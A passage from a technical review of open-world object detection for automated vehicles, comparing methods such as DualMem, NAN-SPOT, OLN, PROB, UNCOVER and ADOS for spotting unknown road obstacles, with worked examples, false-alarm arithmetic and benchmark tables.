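| bare asphalt | (0, 0) | 25 | yes |

The check flags the mattress, but it also flags the foliage and the asphalt and gives them larger distances. A low density means only that a region is not a known object, and that is true of nearly everything in the frame.

Zhang and colleagues found the same ordering in their detector's "not known" probabilities. They trained the detector with a "not known" output, so the result may not carry over exactly to a density score on an ordinary detector.

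An engineer could flag only regions at an intermediate distance, such as between 6 and 18 in the table, much as Blei and colleagues use two confidence thresholds. This would catch the mattress but miss the objects least like the known classes, which detectors already box least often.

### Adding a density model of background

It is better to fit a second density model to background regions and flag only the regions that are untypical under both models. Suppose the background features in the example follow a Gaussian centred on (−1, 0.5), with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1. The asphalt and the foliage then have a squared distance of 0.7 from background, and the mattress has one of 34.

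This method is flawed because engineers would have to train the background model on regions outside the labelled boxes, which also contain cones, bins and barriers. The model would then learn that these objects are typical background, repeating the explicit bias of the detector's own training. The problem would be smaller for an object that never appeared in the training images, such as a mattress.

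In theory, mistakes in the training regions do more damage to models that follow those regions more closely. If 30 of 30,000 background regions show cones, a single Gaussian fitted to all 30,000 barely changes. But for a nearest-neighbour model that looks up the 25 most similar regions, all 25 could be cones, and the model would then score a new cone as ordinary background.

*Knowing the Unknown* uses a model of the coarser kind. It applies principal component analysis to the features of background regions, which yields a limited set of directions D in which those features vary most. It then rebuilds the features z of a new region from these directions alone and measures what is left over:

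r(z) = ‖z − DDᵀz‖

A large remainder means background patterns don't account for the region. Adding this score raised unknown recall by 4.8 to 6.4 percentage points across the three stages of one benchmark; in the first stage, recall rose from 45.4% to 50.4%. The training images contained unlabelled objects of the unknown classes, so this contamination evidently doesn't ruin the method. Rare objects perhaps contribute little to the main directions. But the rest of this detector was trained to find unknown objects, so an ordinary detector might gain less.

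Xiao and colleagues leave the detector unchanged and compare two densities. Their filter, DualMem, takes each box that the detector marked as unknown, cuts out that part of the image and turns it into a feature vector with SigLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures with matching text. It stores such vectors for labelled unknown objects (about 8,000 in the case of PROB) and for background (about 30,000). For a new box, it finds the 25 most similar vectors in each collection and computes, from their cosine similarities sᵢ:

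ℓ = ln [ (1/25) Σ exp(sᵢ / 0.05) ]

The filter deletes a box if its ℓ for background exceeds its ℓ for objects by more than a set limit. Xiao and colleagues chose the limit so that the filter would delete at most 10% of a separate set of labelled unknown objects.

| Filter on PROB's unknown boxes | Background boxes per image | Correct unknown boxes lost | Unknown recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.35 | none | 21.8% |
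| objectness threshold of 0.60 | 5.85 | 13.7% | 20.4% |
| DualMem with PROB's own features | 3.40 | 10.2% | 20.6% |
| DualMem with SigLIP | 3.04 | 6.4% | 20.6% |

Comparing densities works much better than moving the threshold. Xiao and colleagues prefer SigLIP, but PROB's own features gave most of the benefit without another network. A linear classifier on those features separated unknown objects from background with an AUROC of 90.8%, compared with 64.2% for the objectness score that PROB computes from them. So the features contain much of the information needed to separate the two, but PROB loses it when it computes the objectness score.

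The test is easier than real road use, though. The labelled unknown objects in DualMem's collection come from the same 60 COCO classes as those in the test, so the filter had examples of every kind of object it was supposed to keep. It is unknown whether it would keep a mattress if the collection contained none. Even with examples, it often deleted apples, frisbees and handbags. On another detector, HypOW, it deleted 22.6% of the correct boxes despite the 10% limit. Its background collection leaves out labelled COCO objects but probably includes things outside the 80 classes, such as cones. The filter can only remove boxes, so it needs a detector that already outputs boxes for unknown objects.

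### NAN-SPOT: a small classifier on a finished detector

The method in *Beyond Known Objects*, NAN-SPOT, does find unknown objects with an ordinary detector. It starts from a Deformable DETR trained on the 80 COCO classes and leaves its weights alone. For each query, it takes the feature vector z from the last decoder layer and computes the negative-aware norm (NAN), a measure that other researchers had designed for image classification:

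NAN(z) = Σ |zᵢ| / (number of entries zᵢ greater than zero)

The numerator measures the strength of the whole response, and the denominator counts the active features. For example, the made-up vectors (3, 0, −1, 2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) both have a numerator of 6. The first has two active features, so its NAN is 3, while the second has six, so its NAN is 1. A strong response in a few features therefore scores higher than a weak response spread over many.

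By itself the norm is too noisy, so NAN-SPOT feeds it into a small classifier together with four other numbers:

- the highest class confidence
- the size of the box
- the distance from the centre of the box to the nearest image edge
- the shortest distance from any side of the box to the image border

The classifier outputs an objectness score for both known and unknown objects. The better of the two versions tested is a random forest of 100 decision trees, each at most ten levels deep.

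Training the classifier requires images with labels for unknown objects as well as known ones. The researchers used COCO-OOD, a set of 504 images with 1,222 known and 431 unknown objects. They trained the classifier on 80% of the images and used the rest to choose a confidence threshold of 0.25, which balanced accuracy on known classes against recall of unknown objects. Boxes above this threshold keep their known class. The rest count as unknown if their objectness is high and as background if it is low.

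Here is how well each score separates the three groups, by the distance between distributions described earlier:

| Score | Background and unknown | Background and known | Unknown and known |
|---|---|---|---|
| class confidence | 0.126 | 0.530 | 0.405 |
| NAN | 0.195 | 0.366 | 0.172 |
| full objectness score | 0.538 | 0.648 | 0.109 |

Part of the jump to 0.538 could be an artefact, because this distance grows whenever a score spreads out, and training pushes a classifier's outputs towards 0 and 1. But spreading alone is unlikely to explain the jump, because the distance between background and unknown objects more than quadrupled compared with class confidence, while the distance between background and known objects grew by only about a fifth.

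On COCO-Open, NAN-SPOT recalled 39.2% of unknown objects, slightly more than PROB's 37.6%. PROB took 140 hours to train on a data-centre graphics processor, while NAN-SPOT's classifier took about a minute on a consumer one. NAN-SPOT's accuracy on known classes was nearly the same as that of the other detectors in the comparison.

The norm that gives the method its name contributes little. Without it, recall was still 37.4%, about the same as PROB's. Removing class confidence instead lowered recall to 34.7%, and removing any one of the box measurements lowered it by about a point or less. Most of the benefit seems to come from having unknown objects labelled in a few hundred images and using a classifier to combine ordinary detector outputs.

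That is encouraging for engineers, who could label a few hundred road scenes. With only five numbers per box, the classifier also has little scope to memorise kinds of object, so it should work better on a new kind than a collection of stored examples would. But from the box measurements in everyday photographs, it may learn that a large box near the middle is likely to be an object. It could then give a small, distant piece of debris too low a score, so it would need retraining on road images.

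How well it would then work is hard to predict. The paper shows NAN-SPOT marking barriers as unknown in CODA's driving scenes but gives no recall for them. Its detector was also trained on 80 varied classes, far more than a driving detector usually has. The recall figure allows 100 boxes per image, but COCO-Open averages fewer than eight labelled objects per image, so most of those boxes must be duplicates, background or unlabelled objects. The results table gives no precision for unknown objects, and a vehicle's planner needs precision as much as recall.

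### False alarms at ten frames a second

According to Montoya and colleagues, detectors usually produce about 1,000 predictions per image before the confidence threshold. If a score wrongly flagged only 0.1% of them, a rate 50 times lower than the 5% that density scores usually allow on known boxes, it would still raise one false alarm per frame, or 36,000 per hour at ten frames a second.

Real obstacles are rare by comparison. If the vehicle meets one in that hour and flags it correctly in all 50 frames of a five-second approach, about one flag in 700 is correct. To reach one false alarm per hour, the score would have to be wrong on fewer than three regions in 100 million. Neighbouring regions overlap, so non-maximum suppression would merge some of the flags, but far too few to reach that rate. DualMem's 3.04 background boxes per image would still amount to about 30 per second.

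Single flags like these are too unreliable for a vehicle to brake on. It could brake only when the same place has been flagged in three frames in a row, or ignore flags outside its driving path. The next table assumes that 5% of the regions are in the path. How much waiting helps depends on whether errors repeat, so the last column assumes that a wrongly flagged region has a 50% chance of being flagged again in the next frame.

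| Rule | False alarms per hour, errors independent | False alarms per hour, errors repeat |
|---|---|---|
| every flag | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| only in the driving path | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| three frames in a row | 0.036 | 9,000 |
| both rules | 0.0018 | 450 |

The last column is closer to reality, because a tar patch or a hard shadow looks much the same a tenth of a second later, and the score will probably be wrong again. If the errors were independent, tracking would solve the problem. Even 450 false alarms per hour is one every eight seconds. A vehicle could perhaps use such a signal to slow slightly or to point another sensor at the spot, but not to brake hard.

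Both rules also reduce recall somewhat. If the score flags the obstacle in every frame, waiting for the third frame takes 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres. If it flags the obstacle in a random half of the frames, getting three in a row takes 14 frames on average, and the vehicle travels 19 metres. Restricting alarms to the driving path works for a mattress in the lane but delays the warning about an animal running in from the verge. *UNCOVER* (2024), a detector for automated vehicles, filters its unknown detections by depth instead, since such vehicles often have depth information anyway.

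### Monitors that predict a miss

Another kind of program uses the detector's internal activations to predict whether it has missed something. Rahman and colleagues built an early one for traffic signs in 2019. They had noticed that when their detector missed a sign, its feature maps usually still responded strongly at the sign's location.

Their alarm works in four steps:

1. Reduce one feature map to a single layer by taking the maximum over its channels.
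2. Keep the strongly responding areas and draw a box around each, ignoring places where the detector has already reported a sign.
3. For each box, collect the highest response in each of 4,640 channels from across the network.
4. Let a small classifier decide whether the box contains a missed sign or an "imposter", meaning anything else that caused a response.

On Belgian test images, the alarm recognised 80% of the missed signs with a precision of 89.9%. At the same recall, a separate network that looked at the image inside each rejected proposal reached a precision of only 49.0%. In simulated fog, the alarm's precision fell to 76.5%. The recall figure counts only missed signs that left a strong response, so the share of all missed signs recognised is lower. Still, the method doesn't need a proposal, and in principle it could find something like the mattress at 70 metres.

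In practice, its training works against that. If the detector's features respond to an unlabelled cone, the cone becomes a training example of an imposter, and the classifier learns to ignore it. The classifier was meant to catch the detector's omissions, but it then has the same explicit bias. Engineers could avoid this by labelling missed cones as failures, but they would then need labelled unknown objects, as NAN-SPOT does.

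Newer monitors make one prediction for the whole frame. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) averages the features from each of four backbone layers over the image, and a small transformer uses these averages to predict whether the detector missed any vehicle or person. With Faster R-CNN on BDD-100K, the monitor did not flag 3.1% of the frames with a miss, which is a low rate, but its AUROC was just 71.6%, and its other scores imply that about three in ten alarms were false.

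Averaging over the image is a poor way to detect a small obstacle. A mattress that covers 0.2% of the frame supplies 0.2% of the average, and the monitor could not give the planner the obstacle's location. Keser and Knoll suggest that some false alarms point to real gaps, and show two frames with vehicles missing from the labels. The detector had already boxed the unlabelled vehicle in both frames, so these frames are not evidence that the monitor detects objects without a box.

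*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors a laser-based detector over several frames. For every channel it records the mean, standard deviation, maximum and two percentiles, which might preserve more of a small object than the mean alone. A frame counts as an error if the detector missed a road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 68.6% to 70.4%. At the setting that catches 95% of the error frames, the share of good frames with a false alarm fell from 81.8% to 75.9%.

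These results are weak even for known classes. At 80% recall, the monitor would raise an alarm in about 55% of all frames, and fewer than a quarter of those alarms would be correct. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using it to supplement other evidence, not as a standalone alarm.

It is unclear whether either monitor would respond to an unknown object. Their labels cover only known road users, so a frame in which the detector missed only a cone is labelled "no error", and training teaches the monitor not to raise an alarm. The monitors may also rely on how crowded a street is. In *TRIM*, the detector's confidence predicted errors worse than chance, probably, according to Yatbaz and colleagues, because frames with errors tend to contain more objects. A monitor that recognised crowded streets could therefore predict errors fairly well, but it would rate a frame with a mattress in an otherwise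 empty lane as one of the safest. Comparing alarms on the same stretch of road with and without an obstacle would show whether the monitors respond to it, but neither paper includes such a test.

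## Learning objectness that carries over to new kinds of object

The mattress at 70 metres never became a proposal because its objectness score was too low, so no program that re-examines rejected boxes can recover it. Training produced that low score, so several research groups have retrained the part of the detector that decides whether a region contains an object of any kind. Most leave unlabelled regions out of the loss, while others teach the detector what real background looks like.

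### Predicting how well a box fits

*Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify* (Kim, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Object Localization Network (OLN). OLN keeps the two stages of Faster R-CNN, but each stage predicts how well a box fits a labelled object instead of classifying the box as object or background. OLN uses these predictions as its objectness score.

The first stage predicts centerness, which measures how close a location is to the middle of a labelled box. If l, r, t and b are the distances from the location to the left, right, top and bottom edges:

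centerness = √[ min(l, r)/max(l, r) × min(t, b)/max(t, b) ]

Centerness is 1 at the centre of a box and 0 at an edge. A location 60 pixels from the left edge of a car's box, 140 from the right, 40 from the top and 60 from the bottom has a centerness of 0.53. The loss is the absolute difference between prediction and target, so a prediction of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.37. The second stage uses the same loss, but its target is the proposal's IoU with the labelled box. The final score is √(c × b), where c is the predicted centerness and b is the predicted IoU.

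The choice of training examples matters more than these formulas. In the first stage, the training code draws 256 anchors, all of which have an IoU above 0.3 with a labelled box. In the earlier street image with a labelled car and an unlabelled cone, the cone's anchor has an IoU of 0 with the car, so it never enters the loss.

Kim and colleagues trained on the 20 PASCAL VOC classes and tested on the other 60 COCO classes. The figures are average recall in per cent:

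| Detector | 10 boxes | 100 boxes | 1,000 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary proposal network | 7.4 | 20.0 | 32.2 |
| OLN, first stage only | 11.7 | 27.4 | 39.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, both stages | 11.7 | 25.5 | 42.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, no unseen objects among the negatives | 13.3 | 28.7 | 44.3 |
| OLN, both stages | 17.7 | 32.7 | 45.1 |

For the fourth row, they used the labels of the unseen classes to keep those objects out of the background examples. This removed much of the explicit bias but kept the classifier, and it closed 3.2 points of the 7.2-point gap between Faster R-CNN and OLN at 100 boxes. Some of the remaining gap may come from objects outside the 80 COCO classes, which had no labels and so stayed among the background examples.

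OLN's lead is much larger with ten boxes than with 1,000, so it mainly helps by ranking unseen objects higher. The distant mattress needs a higher rank, since the anchor that fitted it ranked 2,350th.

Other researchers soon used fit scores in other detectors. *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* puts centerness into the proposal stage of a full detector. *Extending One-Stage Detection with Open-World Proposals* (2022) reports that IoU works better than centerness in a one-stage detector, partly because IoU is easier to learn.

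### The bias that remains

OLN still learns only from objects of the known classes. Inkawhich (2024) points out that this leaves the implicit bias in place, and the earlier experiments with fewer training classes support this.

Inkawhich and colleagues tried to reduce this bias with a detector now called the Tunable Hybrid Proposal Network (THPN). It has both a classifier and a fit score, and combines them with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

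objectness = λ × classifier score + (1 − λ) × fit score

The same weight, λ, balances the two losses during training. The classifier still learns to treat unlabelled regions as background, so any λ above 0 brings back some of the explicit bias. THPN also trains on pseudo-labels, which a model assigns instead of a person. After the first round of training, THPN runs on its own training images. The training code discards predictions that overlap a labelled box, adds the highest-scoring of the rest as new labels until the total number of labels has grown by 30%, and continues training. It does this three times.

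Here is the effect of λ with the 20 VOC classes, in average recall at 100 boxes:

| Detector | Unseen classes | Known classes |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 25.1 | 60.7 |
| OLN | 33.2 | 59.3 |
| THPN, λ = 0 | 38.9 | 58.9 |
| THPN, λ = 0.10 | 37.1 | 60.9 |
| THPN, λ = 0.50 | 29.6 | 62.8 |

A small λ seems the best choice for a vehicle, because it loses little on unseen classes and does no worse than Faster R-CNN on known ones. When only animals had labels, THPN with λ = 0 reached 24.9 on the unseen classes, against 16.4 for OLN, but this was still far below the 38.9 that THPN reached with 20 varied classes. Pseudo-labels can only come from objects that the detector already ranks fairly high, so they may never include the objects least like the known classes.

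The difference between methods was larger on satellite images of ships. After training on civilian ships alone, Faster R-CNN had a recall of 16.0 on military ships, averaged over several box limits, while OLN reached 38.7 and THPN 49.8. This is encouraging for narrow datasets such as driving footage, although military ships look much more like civilian ships than a mattress looks like a car.

Inkawhich found that detectors using fit scores also often raise false alarms by proposing parts of larger objects, such as a person's hand or a chair leg.

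### PROB: one density for all objects

The density scores described earlier measure how far a box lies from each known class. Zohar, Wang and Yeung (2022), in *PROB*, put a single density on objects in general. PROB's starting point is Deformable DETR, which produces a feature vector q for each of its 100 queries per image. PROB computes objectness from the squared Mahalanobis distance to one mean μ, with one covariance matrix Σ:

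objectness(q) = exp[ −(q − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (q − μ) ]

The formula looks much like a density score on boxes, but the distance means something different. A density score places both a mattress and bare asphalt far from the known classes. In PROB, a mattress should lie close to the mean because it is an object, while asphalt should lie far from it.

Training alternates between two steps:

1. Update μ and Σ from the vectors of all queries, as a moving average over batches of images.
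2. Adjust the network to reduce the squared distance of those queries that match a labelled object.

The detector multiplies each class score by the objectness. If a query on the mattress scores 0.9 for "unknown" and has an objectness of 0.8, its final score is 0.72. A query on a patch of asphalt with the same class score but an objectness of 0.05 has a final score of 0.045.

No term in this objectness loss pushes an unlabelled cone's features away from the mean, but they may drift outward anyway. When μ and Σ are computed from a set of queries, the average squared distance over that set always equals the number of dimensions, which is 256 in PROB. So as training pulls labelled objects inward, the other queries, including those on unlabelled objects, must lie further out on average. The cone's objectness stays high only if its features move inward with those of the labelled objects.

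With 20 known classes, PROB's unknown recall was 19.4%, compared with 7.5% for OW-DETR, an earlier query-based detector. Deformable DETR reached 31.6% when trained with labels for the unknown objects.

But unknown recall is a poor guide to whether PROB's objectness score works. When Zohar and colleagues removed the second training step, unknown recall rose slightly, to 21.1%, while average precision on known classes fell from 59.5 to 39.3. They explain that objectness had become random, so the detector marked many background patches as unknown. This fits Xiao and colleagues' earlier finding that PROB's objectness score separates unknown objects from background rather weakly.

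### UnSniffer

*Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (2023) presents UnSniffer, which learns a "generalised object confidence" from known objects and applies it to unknown ones. It has one classifier for the known classes and another that detects unknown objects using scores that do not depend on class.

On COCO-Mixed, UnSniffer beat the next-best method by 1% in average precision for unknown objects and by 11.2% in F1, which combines precision and recall at one threshold. Average precision covers all thresholds, so part of the F1 advantage may come from a better choice of threshold. In example images from *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection*, VOS and the Mahalanobis score missed surfboards, a keyboard and a cup. The paper attributes these misses to the suppression of unknown objects in training.

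### UNCOVER: how much of a box is occupied

A fit score penalises a badly placed box even when it is full of objects. *UNCOVER* replaces fit with occupancy, the share of the predicted box that labelled objects cover:

occupancy target = area of the predicted box inside any labelled box / area of the predicted box

Suppose two parked cars each fill a labelled box 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, with a gap of half a metre between them. A predicted box around both has an IoU of only 0.44 with either car, but its occupancy is 0.89 because the two labelled boxes cover most of it. Occupancy suits unknown objects as a target because a detector will often place their boxes badly. The network learns this target with a cross-entropy loss.

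UNCOVER adds this output to YOLOX, along with a class for unknown objects. The driving datasets have no labels for that class, so the training code combines street scenes with photographs from COCO or LVIS and labels the other objects in those photographs as unknown. On the road, the detector keeps every box with a sufficient ordinary score. It also keeps boxes that score too low but have an occupancy of at least 0.01, and marks them as unknown.

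The researchers compared occupancy with two other objectness scores in the same detector, trained on the street scenes of Cityscapes plus LVIS. The figures are recall of unknown objects in per cent, at an IoU of 0.5 and with 100 boxes per image:

| Unknown objects | YOLOX objectness | IoU | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes: bins, bags, animals, trailers | 13.2 | 11.7 | 15.7 |
| BDD-100K: traffic signs and lights | 39.4 | 39.3 | 39.4 |
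| Fishyscapes Lost and Found: lost cargo | 48.6 | 52.5 | 58.6 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle images | 75.6 | 73.3 | 77.8 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly images | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.8 |

Occupancy helped most on the lost cargo, which is the closest match to a mattress in the lane. The last two rows are weak evidence because their percentages are consistent with test sets of only 45 and 16 objects. On the obstacle images, the three scores probably found 34, 33 and 35 objects.

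Recall on Cityscapes may be low because, as the researchers point out, these objects are often small and partly hidden in the background. The occupancy target may also contribute. A predicted box on an unlabelled bin has a target of 0, so the explicit bias returns if the loss includes such boxes. Cityscapes training images contain many unlabelled bins and bags, but probably little lost cargo.

Removing one component at a time shows what each adds. On Cityscapes, the false-positive rate counts only the road area and is in parts per thousand:

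| Version | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| full UNCOVER | 15.7% | 6.0 |
| without occupancy | 8.4% | 21.3 |
| without the unknown class | 13.6% | 0.3 |

The researchers attribute the last rate to fewer detections overall, but recall fell by only a seventh, while false positives fell by 95%. The pattern was similar for lost cargo, where recall fell from 58.6% to 48.1% and false positives from 12.6 to 0.8. A vehicle that brakes on these boxes might be better off with occupancy alone. If the rate is a share of the 100 boxes kept per image, 6.0 per thousand means an average of 0.6 false boxes on the road per frame, or six per second at ten frames a second.

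Filtering by depth reduced the Cityscapes rate from 6.0 to 4.6 without lowering recall. The filter removes nearby boxes whose depth changes as smoothly as a flat road's, including boxes around shadows and painted markings.

UNCOVER runs at 26 frames per second on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 15 for PROB. When the researchers trained PROB on Cityscapes, it found 4.4% of the lost cargo. They suspect that transformers need more data than Cityscapes provides. UNCOVER also learned from the varied objects in LVIS, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objectness score, but it does show that a method can do well on everyday photographs and nearly fail on roads.

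### ADOS: is the object on the road?

*Addressing Open-set Object Detection for Autonomous Driving perception* (Bunel, Guériau and colleagues, 2024) instead narrows the task to detecting road users, obstacles in the drivable area and anything that conveys traffic rules. For example, a detector should report a ball crossing the road but not one on a balcony.

Their detector, ADOS, is a Faster R-CNN whose proposal network predicts IoU, trained only on anchors near labelled objects as in OLN. A second output predicts the On Road Object (ORO) score. Its target comes from semantic segmentation labels, which give every pixel a class such as road, pavement or building:

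ORO = drivable pixels in the strip around the box's base / all pixels in that strip

The training code makes the strip by taking the lower third of the box, enlarging it by 30% and leaving out the box itself. Road, pavement and open ground count as drivable. A mattress in the lane has an ORO near 1, and a shop sign on a wall has one near 0. The detector learns where obstacles can be from human labels of the background, so it needs no labels for unknown objects.

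ADOS leaves the classifier of known classes unchanged. It checks the boxes that this classifier rejects as background and marks a box as unknown if its predicted IoU is above 0.5 and its ORO is above 0.4. It reports at most ten unknown objects per image.

Bunel and colleagues tested it on 5,000 CODA images and on 400 images from the driving simulator CARLA, where every object has a label and precision is therefore meaningful. These are the results for unknown objects, in per cent:

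| Detector | CODA recall | CARLA recall | CARLA precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, searching rejected boxes | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| ORE | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Faster R-CNN with predicted IoU | 10 | 11 | 16 |
| ADOS | 8 | 10 | 21 |

Predicting IoU more than doubled recall on real roads, but recall started very low. Adding the ORO score raised precision by five points and lowered recall slightly. Only ADOS was trained on images from the CARLA simulator, which may explain part of its precision. That training also lowered its average precision on COCO's known classes from 0.40 to 0.24.

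Bunel and colleagues consider precision more important than recall, since other sensors can find what the camera misses. But even in simulation, four out of five boxes that ADOS marked as unknown were wrong. They acknowledge that ADOS isn't yet good enough for a system with safety implications.

### Teaching the detector what background looks like

OLN ignores background during training, so nothing lowers the score it gives a wall or a patch of sky. *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background* (Singh, Jones and colleagues, 2025) adds negative examples back, but only from regions that are very unlikely to contain an object.

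They assume that image patches which recur across many photographs are background. Sky, grass, concrete, brick and white walls are their examples. Their method, BOWL, works in three steps:

1. Cut unlabelled images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and compute features for each with DINO, a network trained without labels.
2. Group similar patches and keep one example from each of the 1,000 largest groups.
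3. While training an OLN detector, compare each anchor's DINO features with these examples. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, set the anchor's objectness target to 0.

BOWL computes its loss only on regions that match a labelled object or a background example. When trained on the 20 VOC classes, it reached an average recall of 37.5 on unseen classes, compared with 33.2 for OLN. The gain was 7.6 points for medium-sized objects and zero for large ones. When both methods were trained on all 80 COCO classes and tested on the other LVIS classes, the gain was only 0.9 points. When "person" was the only training class, they scored about the same.

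Much simpler ways to find background did nearly as well. Selecting regions with few edges gave 36.2, so most of the gain seems to come from having fairly clean negatives, however they are chosen. Singh and colleagues did not test BOWL on street scenes, where the most frequent patches might include car doors, crash barriers and fences.

### Regions that are hard to reconstruct

*OW-DAR* (Ye, Xi and Luo, 2026) identifies background without labels or stored examples. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, on the detector's feature maps. Some cells are randomly masked during training, and the autoencoder must fill them in. Background tends to be simple and repetitive, so the autoencoder should rebuild it well and make larger errors on objects, which have more varied structure.

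OW-DAR averages the error inside each candidate box to get a value e. The loss for that box is:

L = exp(−αe) × e²

This loss is largest at e = 2/α and shrinks again beyond that. With α = 1, errors of 0.5, 2 and 6 give losses of 0.15, 0.54 and 0.09. The hardest regions therefore have little influence, and the autoencoder isn't forced to learn to rebuild objects as well. The method then fits one skewed distribution to the errors of foreground regions and another to those of background regions. It estimates the probability that a candidate is an object from the two densities at e:

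s = [ p_object(e) / (p_object(e) + p_background(e)) ]^γ

The exponent γ controls how strict the estimate is. These probabilities serve as soft pseudo-labels for possible unknown objects.

On a COCO benchmark that separates known and unknown classes by broad category, OW-DAR reached an unknown recall of 52.1%, compared with 17.6% for PROB. Its average precision on known classes was 75.1, slightly above PROB's 73.5. Replacing the candidate boxes with random ones lowered unknown recall by only 0.3 points, so the recall hardly depends on good candidates. Ye and colleagues also report that fewer unknown objects were labelled as known classes, but they do not report precision for the boxes marked unknown. Given PROB's result with random objectness, high recall alone does not show that the detector separates objects from road.

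### A grey tyre on asphalt

A worn tyre lying flat on the road is a hard case for methods that learn background. None of these papers tested this case, but how the scores are defined suggests where each would fail.

BOWL could turn the tyre into a negative example. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a tyre 60 centimetres wide and 20 high measures about 15 by 5 pixels at 40 metres. That is less than a third of one DINO patch, and the rest of the patch is asphalt. If such a tyre appears in a training image, its anchor may resemble the stored asphalt closely enough to get a target of 0. If tyres never appear in training, the detector may still give one a low score because it has learned to reject grey, rough surfaces. A concrete block or a pile of bricks could be even more likely to be rejected, because their materials are on Singh and colleagues' list of typical background.

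OW-DAR could miss obstacles with plain surfaces, because its autoencoder may rebuild a smooth grey tyre, a tarpaulin, a sheet of cardboard or a bare mattress almost as well as it rebuilds the road. Gravel, wet reflections and worn lane markings may leave larger reconstruction errors than these obstacles do.

Asphalt surrounds the tyre, so its ORO is near 1 and ADOS would not reject it for its position. ADOS would still miss the tyre if the weak contrast lowered the predicted IoU below 0.5. A low ORO is more likely to make ADOS reject an obstacle wedged between two parked cars, where few of the surrounding pixels are drivable.

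Neither OLN nor THPN with λ = 0 trains on asphalt as a negative, so neither learns to reject the tyre for looking like road. With a larger λ, THPN's classifier does train on background regions such as asphalt, and it may give the tyre a low score. The fit score can also fail, because faint edges make it hard to judge how well a box fits. UNCOVER may have an advantage with the tyre that it wouldn't have with a grey mattress. A box around a car's wheel lies entirely inside the car's labelled box, so its occupancy target is 1, and the detector has learned from thousands of cars that tyres belong to objects.

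## Training an explicit unknown class

The classifier that processed the mattress at 25 metres had four outputs: car, pedestrian, cyclist and background. An explicit unknown class adds a fifth, so the detector can mark a box "unknown" without a later check. The new output needs training examples, but unknown objects have no labels. Researchers therefore either let the detector assign pseudo-labels in its own training images or paint artificial objects into those images at known positions.

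### Pseudo-labels from the detector's own proposals

Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, added an unknown class to Faster R-CNN and named the detector ORE. During training, ORE takes the proposals that overlap no labelled box, labels the k with the highest objectness as unknown, and leaves the rest as background. The unlabelled cone in the earlier street image had an objectness of 0.60, so it would probably rank near the top, and the classifier would learn to call it unknown.

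ORE also has a loss that pulls the features of each class together, including the unknown class, and keeps the classes a set distance apart. It uses an energy score much like the one in VOS to decide whether an object is known or unknown. Joseph and colleagues set the rule for this decision by fitting one distribution to the energies of known objects and another to those of unknown objects, which required images in which unknown objects were labeled.

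Much of ORE's benefit came from its energy score. With the 20 PASCAL VOC classes known, an ordinary Faster R-CNN labelled unknown objects as known classes 13,396 times on the test images. ORE did so 8,234 times with the energy score and 12,064 times without it. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) points out that ORE also continued to train on the images with labelled unknown objects. When ORE's weights were frozen for that step, average precision on known classes fell from 58.45 to 53.96, and ORE marked many known objects as unknown.

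*OW-DETR* (Gupta, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to query-based detectors, which have no proposal network to supply an objectness score. Zohar and colleagues write that it scores each query that matches no labelled object by the average activation of the backbone, then labels the five highest-scoring queries in each image as unknown. According to *O1O* (2024), OW-DETR has two classification outputs, one to separate known from unknown objects and the other to separate objects from background.

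### Objects that never receive a pseudo-label

Joseph and colleagues rely on the proposal network being class-agnostic. It does output no class, but its idea of an object comes entirely from the known classes. Here is what ORE's rule would do in an invented training image:

| Region without a label | Objectness | Label if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| shop window | 0.72 | unknown |
| traffic cone | 0.60 | unknown |
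| litter bin | 0.35 | background |
| bare asphalt | 0.05 | background |
| flat sheet of cardboard | 0.04 | background |

At least in the classifier, training no longer explicitly treats the cone as background. The bin and the cardboard still count as background, so training suppresses them as before. A larger k would include the bin, but any k large enough to include the cardboard would include the asphalt first. An object like the mattress at 70 metres, which ranked 2,350th, would be far too low in the ranking to be included. The rule is circular because it teaches the detector to find the unknown objects that it could already find fairly well.

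OW-DETR's version relies less on a learned objectness score, but each candidate must still come from one of the detector's queries. The same training also shapes the backbone that scores the candidates.

Fang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Recognition of Unknown Objects for Open-World Object Detection*, call this problem label bias. Detectors trained in this way find unknown objects that resemble known ones and treat everything else as background. Their method, MEPU, takes its candidates from programs that need no labels, such as those that group pixels by colour and texture. It then uses reconstruction errors to estimate how likely each candidate is to be an object, much as OW-DAR does. Rounds of self-training add more objects. MEPU's unknown recall was up to 13.9 points higher than that of the best earlier detector.

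The survey *Open World Object Detection* (2024) describes an earlier detector, RE-OWOD, that also used a label-free program, but only to confirm regions that its own proposal network had found. Such a check can remove the shop window from the table, but it can't add the cardboard if the proposal network missed it.

Pseudo-labelling also requires training images that contain unknown objects. *YOLOOC* (2024) criticises OW-DETR and RE-OWOD for relying on this, because new kinds of object may be absent from real training data. Mattresses, unlike cones, appear in very few street scenes, so the detector would have to assign a mattress to the unknown class based on its resemblance to cones, bins and other pseudo-labelled objects.

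### Energy-based separation

*Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (Heo, Park and Park, March 2026) presents DEUS, which is designed to learn more from imperfect pseudo-labels. Heo, Park and Park observe that pseudo-labels for unknown objects often cover parts of known objects or plain background, so the features of known objects, unknown objects and background become mixed.

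DEUS fixes 128 reference directions in feature space, all at equal angles to one another. It assigns 64 of them to known objects and 64 to unknown ones. For a region with features f, it computes one score from each set of directions w:

s_known = ln Σ exp(w_known · f)

s_unknown = ln Σ exp(w_unknown · f)

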